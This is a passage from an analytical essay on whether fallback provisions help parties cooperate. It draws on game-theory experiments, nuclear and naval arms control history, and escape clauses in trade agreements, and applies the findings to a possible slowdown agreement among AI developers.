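A first move can be very small if the parties meet often. In *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021) designed AI agents that risk only a fixed amount on cooperation and then reinvest whatever they gain from it. In one of their stag hunts, each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0.25 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.75. An agent that plays safe by not cooperating is therefore sure of at least 0.25. An agent willing to risk 0.01 can cooperate 4 per cent of the time, and if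 its partner never cooperates, it will lose 0.01 on average and stop.

If its partner follows the same rule, both average about 0.261 in the first round, and each adds the extra 0.011 to what it is willing to risk. They can then cooperate 8 per cent of the time in the second round, 18 per cent in the third, 43 per cent in the fourth and always in the fifth. This calculation assumes each agent can tell how willing the other was to cooperate, not only what it did, which would be hard for rival companies. Roman and colleagues found that agents trained on this principle could cooperate with each other while limiting their losses to hostile opponents, though only in simple games.

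### The right to stay out and the right to leave

*Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) models a game in which players can contribute, free-ride, or stay out for a small fixed income. Suppose each contributor pays 1, the total triples, and all the players in the group share it equally. Each player gains 2 if everyone contributes and nothing if nobody does. A player who stays out gets 1.

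Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003) found that letting students leave a public goods game for a safe income kept cooperation from dying out, but cooperation rose and fell in cycles. When most players contribute, free-riders do best, so free-riding spreads until the game yields nothing. Players then leave for the safe income, and the groups shrink. In a group of two, each unit a player contributes returns 1.5 units to her, so contributing becomes worthwhile again, the game attracts more players, and the cycle restarts.

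The option to stay out can also separate cooperators from defectors. Experimenters have repeatedly found that people who cooperate expect more cooperation from others than free-riders do. In *Social Welfare, Cooperators' Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game* (1993), Orbell and Dawes therefore predicted that people who meant to defect would decline to play a prisoner's dilemma more often than people who meant to cooperate, because they expected to meet other defectors. The experiment supported this prediction, and people earned more when they were free to decline. This sorting depends on defectors expecting others to defect, so a company that planned to cheat but was confident that its rivals would comply would still want to join an agreement.

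Letting people withdraw after committing has had less encouraging results. Dorsey (1992) let members of four-person groups change their planned contributions until a deadline. They contributed 11.5 per cent of their money when they could raise or lower their plans and 23 per cent when they could only raise them, compared with 26 per cent in a similar experiment without revisions. People who could see that others were giving little used the right to withdraw to give less themselves.

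A veto protects everyone from being exploited, but it can also block most cooperation. Banks, Plott and Porter (1988) had groups vote on their contributions after making them, and a single vote against returned everyone's money. When nobody objected, groups achieved 57.5 per cent of the possible gains, but this happened in only 13 per cent of rounds. The veto left almost everyone worse off, because groups with it achieved just 8 per cent on average, compared with 32 per cent in an earlier experiment without a vote.

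### Thresholds and conditional promises

A higher threshold can increase contributions but also make failure more likely. Suleiman and Rapoport (1992) gave each member of a five-person group five tokens. As the threshold rose from 10 tokens to 15 and then 20, people contributed more of their tokens (53, 66 and 73 per cent), but groups reached the threshold less often (85, 80 and 39 per cent of the time). The same may happen with an agreement that takes effect only with nearly full participation.

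Letting people act in turn can solve part of this problem. Erev and Rapoport (1990) studied groups of five that needed three contributors to succeed. When everyone chose at once, 43 per cent of people contributed, but only 14 per cent of groups succeeded. When members chose one after another and saw the earlier choices, 45 per cent contributed and 67 per cent of groups succeeded. Fewer contributions went to waste because later members could see whether the group still needed them. Early movers took a greater risk and made most of the choices that were mistakes according to theory.

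Talking can produce promises that depend on one another even when nobody enforces them. Orbell, Dawes and van de Kragt (1990) studied groups of fourteen who discussed a prisoner's dilemma before playing it. Their results fitted a rule that a promise binds nobody until everyone has made it. Under that rule, one person who stayed silent could release all the others from their promises, the same weakness as in the unanimous vote. Only about half of the groups got a promise from every member.

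Conditional promises also need a clear condition. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, told groups that they would all suffer a catastrophe unless their contributions reached a threshold. When people knew the threshold, they were in a coordination game and nearly always avoided the catastrophe. Uncertainty about the catastrophe's severity made little difference. But when people didn't know the threshold, each could hope that contributing slightly less would do no harm. This turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed.

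AI developers face this kind of uncertainty if nobody knows which level of capability is dangerous. A refund for lone cooperators would do little to help, because the problem is the temptation to contribute less. Agreeing on a specific test result that triggers a slowdown could help if the parties treat it as the real limit.

Barrett and Dannenberg's later paper, *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016), tested a process in which players pledged contributions and then reviewed one another's performance. The prospect of review raised what players promised more than what they gave, so a review without consequences is a weak fallback against broken promises.

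### From the laboratory to an agreement

| Fallback | Effect on cooperation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refund if the group fails | Little or none with all-or-nothing contributions; helps when people choose the amount | Moderate: several experiments, with mixed results |
| Refund and bonus | Funded projects rise from 44% to between 60 and 67% | Moderate: several experiments by one circle of researchers |
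| Outside option given up beforehand | Can lead players to the best outcome | Mixed: about as many failures as successes |
| Paid message | Harmful if the price discourages useful messages | Mixed |
| Investment in the joint project | Partner 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate | Good for this game: one large experiment |
| Right to stay out | Keeps cooperation from dying out and may attract cooperators | Moderate: theory and a few experiments |
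| Right to withdraw a contribution | Lower contributions | Weak: one small experiment |
| Veto for every member | Gains fall from 32% to 8% of what was possible | Weak: one experiment, compared with an earlier one |
| Acting in turn | Groups succeed far more often with similar contributions | Weak: one small experiment |
| Pledges with review | Raises promises more than contributions | Weak: one experiment |

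The stakes in these experiments were small. Students earned about $26 on average in the crowdfunding experiment and $32 in the investment experiment. In games that resemble a prisoner's dilemma, people have tended to contribute less when experimenters raised the stakes, though few researchers have repeated the comparison. So these experiments are a doubtful guide to how companies would act if they could lose billions by cooperating.

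The participants also gave up nothing else by taking part. At a Foresight Institute event, someone asked Tabarrok why his subjects sometimes didn't contribute. He replied that real money gave them a reason to contribute, but that they faced no real opportunity cost because they were already in the laboratory (Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*). A developer that commits to a slowdown and waits for others to join may lose customers and staff in the meantime, so a bonus large enough to persuade a student in a laboratory could be far too small for the developer.

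The fact that participants were students may matter less than their certainty about the rules. In the crowdfunding experiment, they could trust that the researchers would pay the bonus and that the total on the screen was correct. An AI developer couldn't be sure of either, and Andreoni's sellers, who could choose whether to pay, kept their word about one time in six.

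## What does arms control show about fallbacks?

Governments that limit their weapons risk far more than a student with $5 at stake, and their treaties often state what each government may do if the limits fail. Nuclear testing is the best case to study because the same countries tried an informal moratorium, then a treaty covering some tests, then a treaty covering all of them.

### The moratorium of 1958–61

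Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the fallout alarmed people around the world (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). In March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if nobody else tested, according to the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. After a burst of tests that autumn, all three stopped for nearly three years, so these conditional commitments worked quickly.

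The moratorium had no inspectors and no penalties. Each country's fallback was to start testing again. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to do so, but it held off. A fallback like this favours whoever uses it first. On 31 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded its first device the next day. President Kennedy wanted the first American reply to be bigger than the first Soviet test, which had a yield of at least 100 kilotons, but the test the United States managed on 15 September yielded only 2.6 kilotons. The United States did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962, partly because Kennedy worried about opinion abroad.

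The United States had briefly been the only side cooperating, but like Jervis's well-fed hunter, it could survive being let down. Shortly before the Soviet tests, a panel of scientists had told Kennedy that the country would keep some technological lead for a while even without testing. At the end of the year, American and British experts still thought the United States was ahead overall, but they believed the Soviet Union could overtake it within two or three years if the Soviets alone tested in the atmosphere. The United States could therefore withstand one surprise, but it could not safely go on cooperating alone. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

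### Three inspections or eight

Meanwhile, negotiators trying to agree on a permanent ban on all tests could not settle how to inspect it. A small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union about 20 times a year. In 1960 the Soviet Union offered three visits. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for eight to ten, and Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five, but the Soviet Union would not go above three.

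The gap was partly due to a mistake. American data from 1958 suggested that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes than experts had thought, which meant more events to inspect. The estimate was far too high, but the work behind it was so secret that the error took several years to become known. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had a different reason to resist inspections. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

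A smaller agreement had been on offer since April 1959, when Britain and the United States proposed banning nuclear tests only in the atmosphere and under water. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes this proposal as a first step towards a full ban. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had resisted the idea that January because he feared the Soviet Union would use it to break off the talks and leave the United States with the blame. In August 1962 the two Western governments presented two drafts at the same time, one for a full ban and one for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. American officials called the second their "fall-back position". The Soviet Union rejected both.

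In July 1963 Khrushchev himself called for the smaller ban. When the negotiators met in Moscow two weeks later, he withdrew all his concessions on inspection, and before the end of the month the three governments agreed on the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty (also known as the Limited Test Ban Treaty).

The smaller ban succeeded because each party had little to fear from the others cheating. Countries could detect most atmospheric tests from outside the testing country, and all of them could still test underground. The American military chiefs had rejected a full ban without on-site inspection, but they considered inspection unnecessary if underground testing was allowed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*.

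Khrushchev withdrew his offers of inspections once the smaller treaty was within reach, which fits the prediction that a smaller agreement makes the larger one slightly harder to achieve. But the two sides had already been deadlocked over the number of inspections for three years, so the smaller treaty probably did little to prevent a full ban in 1963.

### The price of the Joint Chiefs' support

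The treaty still needed the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, and it would probably have failed if the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had testified against it. Their terms, set out in the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, were an aggressive programme of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories, the means to resume atmospheric testing promptly, and better detection of foreign tests. Having seen the moratorium end, they worried that the Soviet Union might abruptly abandon the treaty and begin a large series of tests.

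Only the last two safeguards protected a country that kept the treaty while the other side broke it. Readiness to test would reduce the harm from a Soviet breach, and better detection would let the United States learn of one sooner. The underground tests and the laboratories would benefit the weapons programme whether or not anyone cheated. They were closer to a concession to win the Chiefs' consent, and they limited how much the treaty could slow the arms race.

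The treaty also let a country leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" connected with its subject had endangered the country's supreme interests. The White House thought such a clause essential to winning over the Senate. American officials were thinking of China, which had not yet tested a weapon and was unlikely to sign. They did not want the treaty to bind the United States while China tested.

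The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. In a speech reprinted in the *Congressional Record* as *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, one senator cited Kennedy's assurances that underground tests would continue and that the country would stay ready to resume the tests the treaty banned. This is fairly direct evidence that the safeguards helped reassure doubters, although years of public campaigning against fallout had also made the treaty popular.

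As the Americans had feared, China tested its first weapon in October 1964, and it carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union used the withdrawal clause. The right to leave may have worked without being used, as deposit insurance can work without anyone making a claim. To stay ready for atmospheric testing, the United States maintained ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff until 1993, at a total cost of between $1.6 billion and $3 billion. Nobody can tell how much this readiness discouraged a Soviet breach, since the Soviet Union may not have wanted to leave.

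### Did the partial ban replace the full one?

The 1963 treaty removed the most popular reason for wanting a full ban. People who feared strontium in their children's milk had less to fear once the superpowers moved their tests underground, even though the arms race continued. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground testing routine. Hundreds of underground explosions followed (MacDonald, *The Partial Test Ban Treaty*, 2013).

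The safeguards also gave the weapons laboratories a continuing programme to defend. In 1977 the Joint Chiefs of Staff again advised against a full ban and warned against an unverified or unilateral moratorium (*Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing*, 1980). A full ban did not open for signature until 1996, 33 years after the partial one.

Still, a full ban had little prospect in 1963. Negotiators had not agreed on inspection, the Joint Chiefs did not support a ban, and it would have needed 67 votes in the Senate. Without the partial treaty, testing in the atmosphere would most likely have continued. The treaty therefore seems to have eased the pressure for a full ban without preventing one that was within reach. The drafters could have kept up more of that pressure by making the treaty expire after a few years unless the parties extended it to underground tests.

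### The same safeguards in 1999

President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 and offered the Senate safeguards closely modelled on those of 1963. The White House's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* (1997) lists six, including well-funded laboratories, better monitoring and the ability to resume testing. Under the sixth, which went further than any of the 1963 safeguards, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test if the government could no longer certify that an important type of weapon was safe and reliable.

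In October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, 19 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. The resolution that senators voted down included the six safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

This vote counts against the idea that a good fallback is enough. One explanation is that the treaty required the United States to give up more. In 1963 it could keep testing underground, but in 1999 it would have had to rely on a $4.5-billion-a-year programme of experiments and computer models to keep its weapons reliable. The directors of the three weapons laboratories called this "uncharted waters". They supported the treaty on condition that the Senate adopted the safeguards and fully funded the programme. According to the Congressional Record, one senator saw their need for so much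 prompting and so many conditions as a sign of doubt. Asking for protection can reveal nervousness, and here it gave the treaty's opponents an argument.

A right to withdraw also reassures only those who expect someone to use it. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, contends that the US government is reluctant to act on other countries' violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If senators thought the same in 1999, the president's promise would have done little to reassure them.

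Politics also played a large part in the result. The Senate's Republican leaders scheduled the vote at short notice, allowed 18 hours of debate and limited each party's leadership to one amendment. Sixty-two senators said they preferred to postpone the vote, but a few of the treaty's firmest opponents blocked a delay. The defeat is therefore weak evidence about what the safeguards could have achieved after longer hearings.

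The existing moratorium may have hurt the treaty as well. The United States had stopped testing in 1992, so senators could reject the treaty without restarting tests. George W. Bush, then running for president, opposed the treaty but supported the moratorium. In the hunters' terms, P was already fairly high, so a formal ban offered less of an improvement.

There is now less reason for that comfort. The treaty has 179 ratifications but is still not in force, and the major powers' voluntary moratorium is now in doubt, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). Any one of 44 named countries can block the treaty by not ratifying it. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, as Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

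### A clause for matching outsiders

The naval treaties between the world wars used a different fallback, which let members respond to a country outside the agreement without abandoning their limits altogether. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan, but France and Italy refused these caps. The treaty's "escalator" clause allowed a member to exceed its limits if an outsider's new ships materially affected its security. The member had to tell the others how much it was adding and why, and they could then add in proportion. Britain invoked the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers.

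By then Japan had walked out of talks on a successor treaty. The United States, Britain and France signed one anyway in March 1936. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan did not accept it by April 1937. The treaty also had a broader escalator clause. Japan refused the gun limit, and in early 1938 it refused to say what it was building. The three signatories then invoked the clause and agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons, but Japan had already begun the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

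The clause protected countries that kept the limits against one that did not. It helped three of them sign without Japan, and when they needed larger ships, they moved together to a higher limit instead of each choosing its own. But it gave Japan no reason to return. Japan objected mainly because it wanted a navy equal to the American and British ones, and protection against cooperating alone could not resolve that objection.

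The delay was also a problem because a country can match only what it knows about. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute the naval agreements to how easily spies could watch a shipyard during the years it took to build a battleship. They credit the treaties with restraining spending on large warships for over a decade. In 1932 the British Admiralty thought nobody could hide the number of ships or the size of their guns, but Japan hid the *Yamato*'s 18-inch guns.

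### A fallback that was also a threat

In December 1979 NATO made a "dual-track" decision about the Soviet Union's new SS-20 missiles, which could reach Western Europe. The United States would offer talks on limiting such missiles, and if the talks failed, NATO would deploy 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983. This fallback would protect NATO and also make failure worse for the Soviet Union.

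This is the reverse of improving an outside option. If both of the hunters' payoffs for playing safe fall by half a unit, the cooperation threshold drops from two-thirds to one-half. But the same deployment could raise NATO's own threshold, because anyone who wanted the missiles for their own sake had less reason to bargain them away.

The threat did not work at first. The deployments began in November 1983, and the Soviet Union left the talks. Negotiations resumed in 1985, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The deployment may have helped, since the Soviet Union was now giving up its missiles in exchange for the removal of existing missiles instead of the cancellation of planned ones.

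Coe and Vaynman emphasise inspection instead. In the first round, the United States demanded inspections of almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either. In the second round, the United States proposed continuous access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing how the permitted missiles worked. The Soviet leadership had also changed, and the new leaders came to suspect that their military was resisting inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

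These explanations are compatible, because the deployment could have given the Soviet Union a reason to want a treaty and the new inspections could have made one feasible. But a new Soviet leader, new missiles and new inspection methods all arrived within a few years, so this one case can't show how much the fallback contributed.

### First steps taken alone

Sometimes a government can cut its weapons first and lose little if nobody follows. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defensive research. The United States risked little if other countries kept theirs, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and many of its officials doubted that biological weapons had much military use. Negotiations on a worldwide ban soon made progress, and countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972.

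The Soviet Union also signed the convention, which had no inspectors, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, who had helped to run the programme, later said that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. So the step was low-regret for the United States in a narrow sense, but it did not lead the Soviet Union to cooperate.

President George H. W. Bush's cuts of September 1991 had a better result. He announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships, and he invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. There was no treaty and no inspection. The United States risked little because the Soviet Union's military alliance had just dissolved, and it could gain a lot because the Soviet state was losing control of its territory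 and might lose control of its warheads. American officials later complained that Russia had not completed everything it promised, but both sides withdrew thousands of weapons.

These cases probably turned out differently because the other side wanted different things. Gorbachev also had good reasons to gather up scattered warheads, while Soviet planners still saw a use for biological weapons. A step also reveals little about a state's intentions if the state gives up little by taking it. Giving up a weapon it hardly needs is safe, but a suspicious rival may see the move as merely safe and not as evidence of good intentions.

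### How much inspection is too much?

Khrushchev's fear of inspectors is an example of a problem that Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Inspection has to be close enough to catch a country that cheats, but not so close that it reveals weaknesses an enemy could exploit. They model two countries, one that might secretly arm and one that watches it. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the first country keeps its promise if

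(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × reward ≥ λ × gain − cost

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher notices an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. The reward is what the cheating country loses when the deal ends, and the gain is what it gets from a successful effort. The left side includes the chance of success because the watcher learns at once that the other country has armed, and ends the deal.

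Suppose an attempt to cheat has a 20 per cent chance of success, costs 1 and would bring a gain of 30, while the deal is worth 10. Inspectors then need at least a 38 per cent chance of noticing the attempt. If the gain is 50, they need an 88 per cent chance. Suppose also that inspections good enough to catch more than 60 per cent of attempts would show the inspecting country how to attack successfully. A deal is then possible if the gain is 30, with inspections that catch between 38 and 60 per cent of attempts, but not if the gain is 50. Coe and Vaynman find that without this danger some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the countries could add inspectors.

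Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed visits to presidential palaces and to the office that handled concealing weapons and Saddam Hussein's personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and had used inspection teams for spying. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Britain also refused inspections of its forces between the world wars. States usually worry that inspections will reveal secret strength, but Britain was more worried that France would see how weak its forces were.

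The theory persuasively explains why verification fails, but a government can also cite secrecy to reject a deal it dislikes for other reasons. The danger that inspections will expose secrets can also change. In the INF talks, a better sensor and a less suspicious leadership reduced it. Inspectors of AI data centres would face a similar problem with trade secrets and model weights.

### When a hedge looks like preparation to cheat

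A party's fallback often consists of things it would also need to break the agreement. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited the strategic warheads that the United States and Russia could deploy but not those they kept in storage. The United States kept a large reserve in case relations worsened or one type of weapon failed. Russian officials thought this reserve would let the United States put warheads back on its missiles much faster than Russia could build new ones.

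Readiness to test is ambiguous in the same way. In September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry called American preparations for testing a direct threat to the moratorium, according to *Rússia alerta para preparativos dos EUA para retomar testes nucleares* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil. Russia has an obvious interest in saying so, but an outside observer would struggle to tell whether a country is preparing to answer someone else's test or to test first.

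Coe and Vaynman's formula shows why hedges can both help and hurt. Cheating gains a state less if the other side is ready to respond. In the example, a hedge that cut that gain from 50 to 30 would lower the detection rate inspectors need from 88 to 38 per cent, making a deal possible. The Joint Chiefs reasoned similarly in 1963, when they judged that secret Soviet tests would make little difference to the military balance as long as the United States maintained its safeguards.

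However, if the country under inspection hedges too, it can break out faster. Suppose its preparations double the chance that a secret effort succeeds, from 20 to 40 per cent, while the gain remains 30. Then even inspectors who noticed every secret effort could not deter the country from trying. So hedging makes it safer for a country to cooperate, but it also makes the country's promise harder for others to believe.

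A hedge is less alarming if it is slow to use and easy to see. A test site that needs six months of visible work gives others time to respond, unlike warheads stored next to their missiles. Hedges like this are harder to arrange when the equipment also has civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian technology. Between the world wars, governments never agreed on limits for air forces, partly because factories that built airliners could switch to building bombers.

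### How far hindsight shapes the reading

| Case | Fallback | Bearing on the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Freedom to resume testing | Supports it: little protected the party that stopped last |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Smaller ban, readiness to test, right to withdraw | Supports it, though the smaller ban reduced pressure for a full one |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | Similar safeguards and a pledge to withdraw if necessary | Counts against relying on safeguards alone |
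| London naval treaties, 1930 and 1936 | Right to match outsiders | Mixed: kept members together but did not bring Japan back |
| Dual-track decision and INF Treaty | Deployment if talks failed | Mixed: consistent with a useful threat, but much else changed |
| Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | Nuclear deterrent if others kept biological weapons | Counts against assuming that a low-regret step will bring others along |
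| Reciprocal cuts, 1991 | Small loss if the other side did nothing | Weak support: both sides already wanted the cuts |

These verdicts depend heavily on when one makes them. The dual-track decision looked like a failure in 1984, when the missiles were in place and the Soviet Union had left the talks, but like a triumph by 1988. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* now lists the treaty among the agreements that states have abandoned. Nixon's renunciation seemed to have led the Soviet Union to disarm, until Russia admitted to the secret programme in 1992.

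The withdrawal clause in the 1963 test ban treaty is harder to judge fairly. Because nobody used it, it now looks like a low-risk form of reassurance. If the Soviet Union had left after China's first nuclear test, historians might blame the same clause for the treaty's collapse. Its drafters could not have known what would happen, so it is better to ask whether the clause was a reasonable risk in 1963. It probably was, since the Senate's consent was in doubt and atmospheric tests would likely have continued without the treaty.

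Famous cases are also unrepresentative. Historians write more about treaties that governments signed than about proposals that failed because a fallback was missing or too generous, and statistical studies of many treaties can correct this only in part. American archives are also far more open than Soviet ones, so historians know in detail how safeguards reassured American generals and senators, but much less about what those safeguards led Soviet leaders to expect.

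## Do treaties with escape clauses and conditional pledges do better?

Statistical studies cover hundreds of agreements, including obscure ones, so they depend less on famous treaties than case histories do. But many of them concern a different kind of fallback, the escape or withdrawal clause. An escape clause lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation under stated conditions, and a withdrawal clause lets it leave the treaty. Both can protect a party against changes in its own circumstances, such as a recession or a new government, as well as against cheating by others.

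In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) found escape clauses in 19 per cent and withdrawal clauses in 70 per cent of a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Koremenos reports elsewhere that many of the agreements also had an end date, including more than 80 per cent of the economic ones and just over half of the environmental ones. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent of the sample, had none of the three. Since almost every treaty has some way out, researchers can learn more by comparing kinds of exit than by comparing treaties with and without one.

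Countries seldom use the right to leave. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reports 1,546 withdrawals from the 5,416 multilateral treaties registered between 1945 and 2004, all of them from 191 treaties (3.5 per cent). The unused withdrawal clause in the 1963 test ban was therefore ordinary. Not every withdrawal was a failure. Some countries left an old treaty because they had joined its replacement, and the United States left two United Nations agencies to press for changes and later rejoined them.

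### Why escaping should cost something

An escape clause might help sustain cooperation, even though making it more comfortable to stop cooperating ought to discourage it, as a better outside option does. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains why with a model in which two governments play a repeated prisoner's dilemma over trade barriers. Each is sometimes under unexpected pressure from its own industries to raise them. If the only response to a broken promise is to end the agreement, one year of such pressure can destroy it. An escape clause lets a government raise its barriers for that year, accept a penalty and then return to the agreement.

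Suppose the future benefits of an agreement are worth 9 to a government, and breaking its promise would bring it 2 in an ordinary year and 12 in a bad one. The table below shows what the government does depending on how much it loses by using the escape clause. For simplicity, the future benefits stay at 9.

| Cost of escaping | Ordinary year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| No escape clause | Keeps its promise | Breaks the agreement for good |
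| 1 | Escapes | Escapes |
| 5 | Keeps its promise | Escapes, then returns |
| 10 | Keeps its promise | Breaks the agreement for good |

If the penalty for using the escape clause is 1, the government uses it every year and the agreement achieves little. If the penalty is 10, the government never uses the clause, so it has no effect. At 5, the government keeps its promise in ordinary years and uses the clause only in bad ones, and the agreement survives. Nobody has to force the government to accept the penalty, because accepting it shows that the government intends to return to compliance. The other members need only a reliable way to check that it has accepted the penalty.

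Rosendorff and Milner also expect escape clauses to make agreements easier to conclude. If terms will bind for decades, each side has a reason to hold out for better ones. The right to escape makes the original terms matter less, so the parties may settle sooner.

Governments have used treaty escapes more often when they didn't have to compensate anyone. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it harmed or accept retaliation. Helfer reports that countries invoked this clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. An anti-dumping duty, which a country may charge on goods that a foreign company sells below "fair value", requires no compensation. Rosendorff and Milner put the number of anti-dumping cases at more than two thousand between 1970 and about 2000. The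 two measures apply in different circumstances, so the compensation requirement may not explain the whole difference.

However, the main GATT clause stopped working as the model predicts. Helfer reports that compensation and retaliation became rare even as countries used the clause more. Members came to rely instead on rules about when a country could use the clause, and on their right to challenge its reasons. When the United States put emergency tariffs on steel in 2002, other members challenged them at the WTO. Having to prove an emergency can therefore partly replace a penalty.

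The proof needed to invoke an escape clause has to be hard to manufacture. Buzard, in *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions*, argues that an ordinary escape clause stops working if lobbyists can create the political pressure that triggers it. She suggests this may be why WTO rules tie emergency tariffs to measurable economic indicators. A clause in an AI agreement that let a company speed up whenever it faced "competitive pressure" would have the same weakness, since the company could nearly always find some.

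Another difficulty is that all members might want to escape at once. Members tolerate an escape partly because they may want one themselves later, but many simultaneous escapes could quickly leave few members bound by the agreement. Davis and Pelc hypothesise in *Cooperation in Hard Times* that governments show more restraint when a crisis is widespread than when they face it alone. Rival AI developers might not show such restraint, because a breakthrough that tempted one of them to escape could tempt the others to follow.

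### Do escape clauses bring states in?

The best-known test of whether escape clauses bring states into an agreement concerns anti-dumping duties. WTO rules allow these duties, but a country needs its own law and procedures to impose them. WTO members without such a law therefore have less room to escape their commitments than members with one.

Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, found that countries with an anti-dumping system were significantly more likely to join the WTO, agreed to tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice. All three findings support the idea that escape clauses can help countries cooperate.

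A simple comparison could not have established this, because countries choose whether to have an anti-dumping law. For example, 50 confident states might keep 90 per cent of their promises whether or not a treaty has an escape clause. Another 50 cautious states might keep 60 per cent of their promises without a clause and 70 per cent with one, but refuse to sign a treaty that lacks one. The confident states might then sign a strict treaty and the cautious ones a flexible treaty.

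The escape clause raised compliance by 10 percentage points among the states that had it, and it brought in 50 states that would otherwise have stayed out. But a researcher who compared the two treaties would find 90 per cent compliance in the strict one and 70 per cent in the flexible one, and might conclude that the clause lowered compliance by 20 points. This comparison has a selection problem, because states with the clause differ from states without it in ways that also affect their behaviour.

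*The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions* (Kucik 2010) compares the trade agreements Turkey made with Slovakia and Hungary in 1998. Both removed tariffs on industrial goods within three years. The Slovak agreement restricted all the common escape measures, while the Hungarian one restricted only two. But Hungary imported $64 million of competing goods from Turkey that year and Slovakia only $20 million, so Hungary was more exposed even allowing for its larger economy. If Hungary had later raised more barriers, the looser rules might have been the cause, or Hungarian producers might have demanded protection under any rules.

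Kucik found a similar pattern in 330 trade agreements made since 1960. The balance between industries that compete with imports and those that export strongly predicted how flexible an agreement was. So countries do not acquire escape clauses at random, and researchers who ignore this can easily mistake the effect of a country's industries for the effect of the clause.

The bias can also make an escape clause look better than it is. A government that has already decided to open its markets may pass an anti-dumping law in preparation, and the law then seems to have caused the opening. Kucik and Reinhardt found that countries joining the WTO were more likely to adopt such laws. They therefore modelled the decision to have a law together with what the country did afterwards, and the three results remained after this correction.

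Such a correction usually needs a factor that affects whether a country has the law but does not otherwise affect its trade policy. Such factors are hard to find, and critics can always argue that one affects trade policy in some other way. Researchers can also compare the same country before and after it gains an escape clause, which removes differences that stay constant, such as geography. But a new government might change both the law and the tariffs in the same year. Random assignment would solve the problem, and it was possible in the experiments on refunds and exit rights, but nobody can randomly assign treaties to governments. Kucik and Reinhardt's findings are therefore good evidence about joining the WTO, though weaker than a successful experiment on the same question would be.

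### Deeper promises and more ways out

An agreement's depth is how far it restricts what its members may do. In *The politics of trade agreement design*, Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015) measured the depth of 587 trade agreements signed between 1945 and 2009 by counting how many of 48 possible commitments each contained, on matters such as services, investment and patents. They also counted how many of four escape provisions each had, including emergency tariffs and anti-dumping duties.

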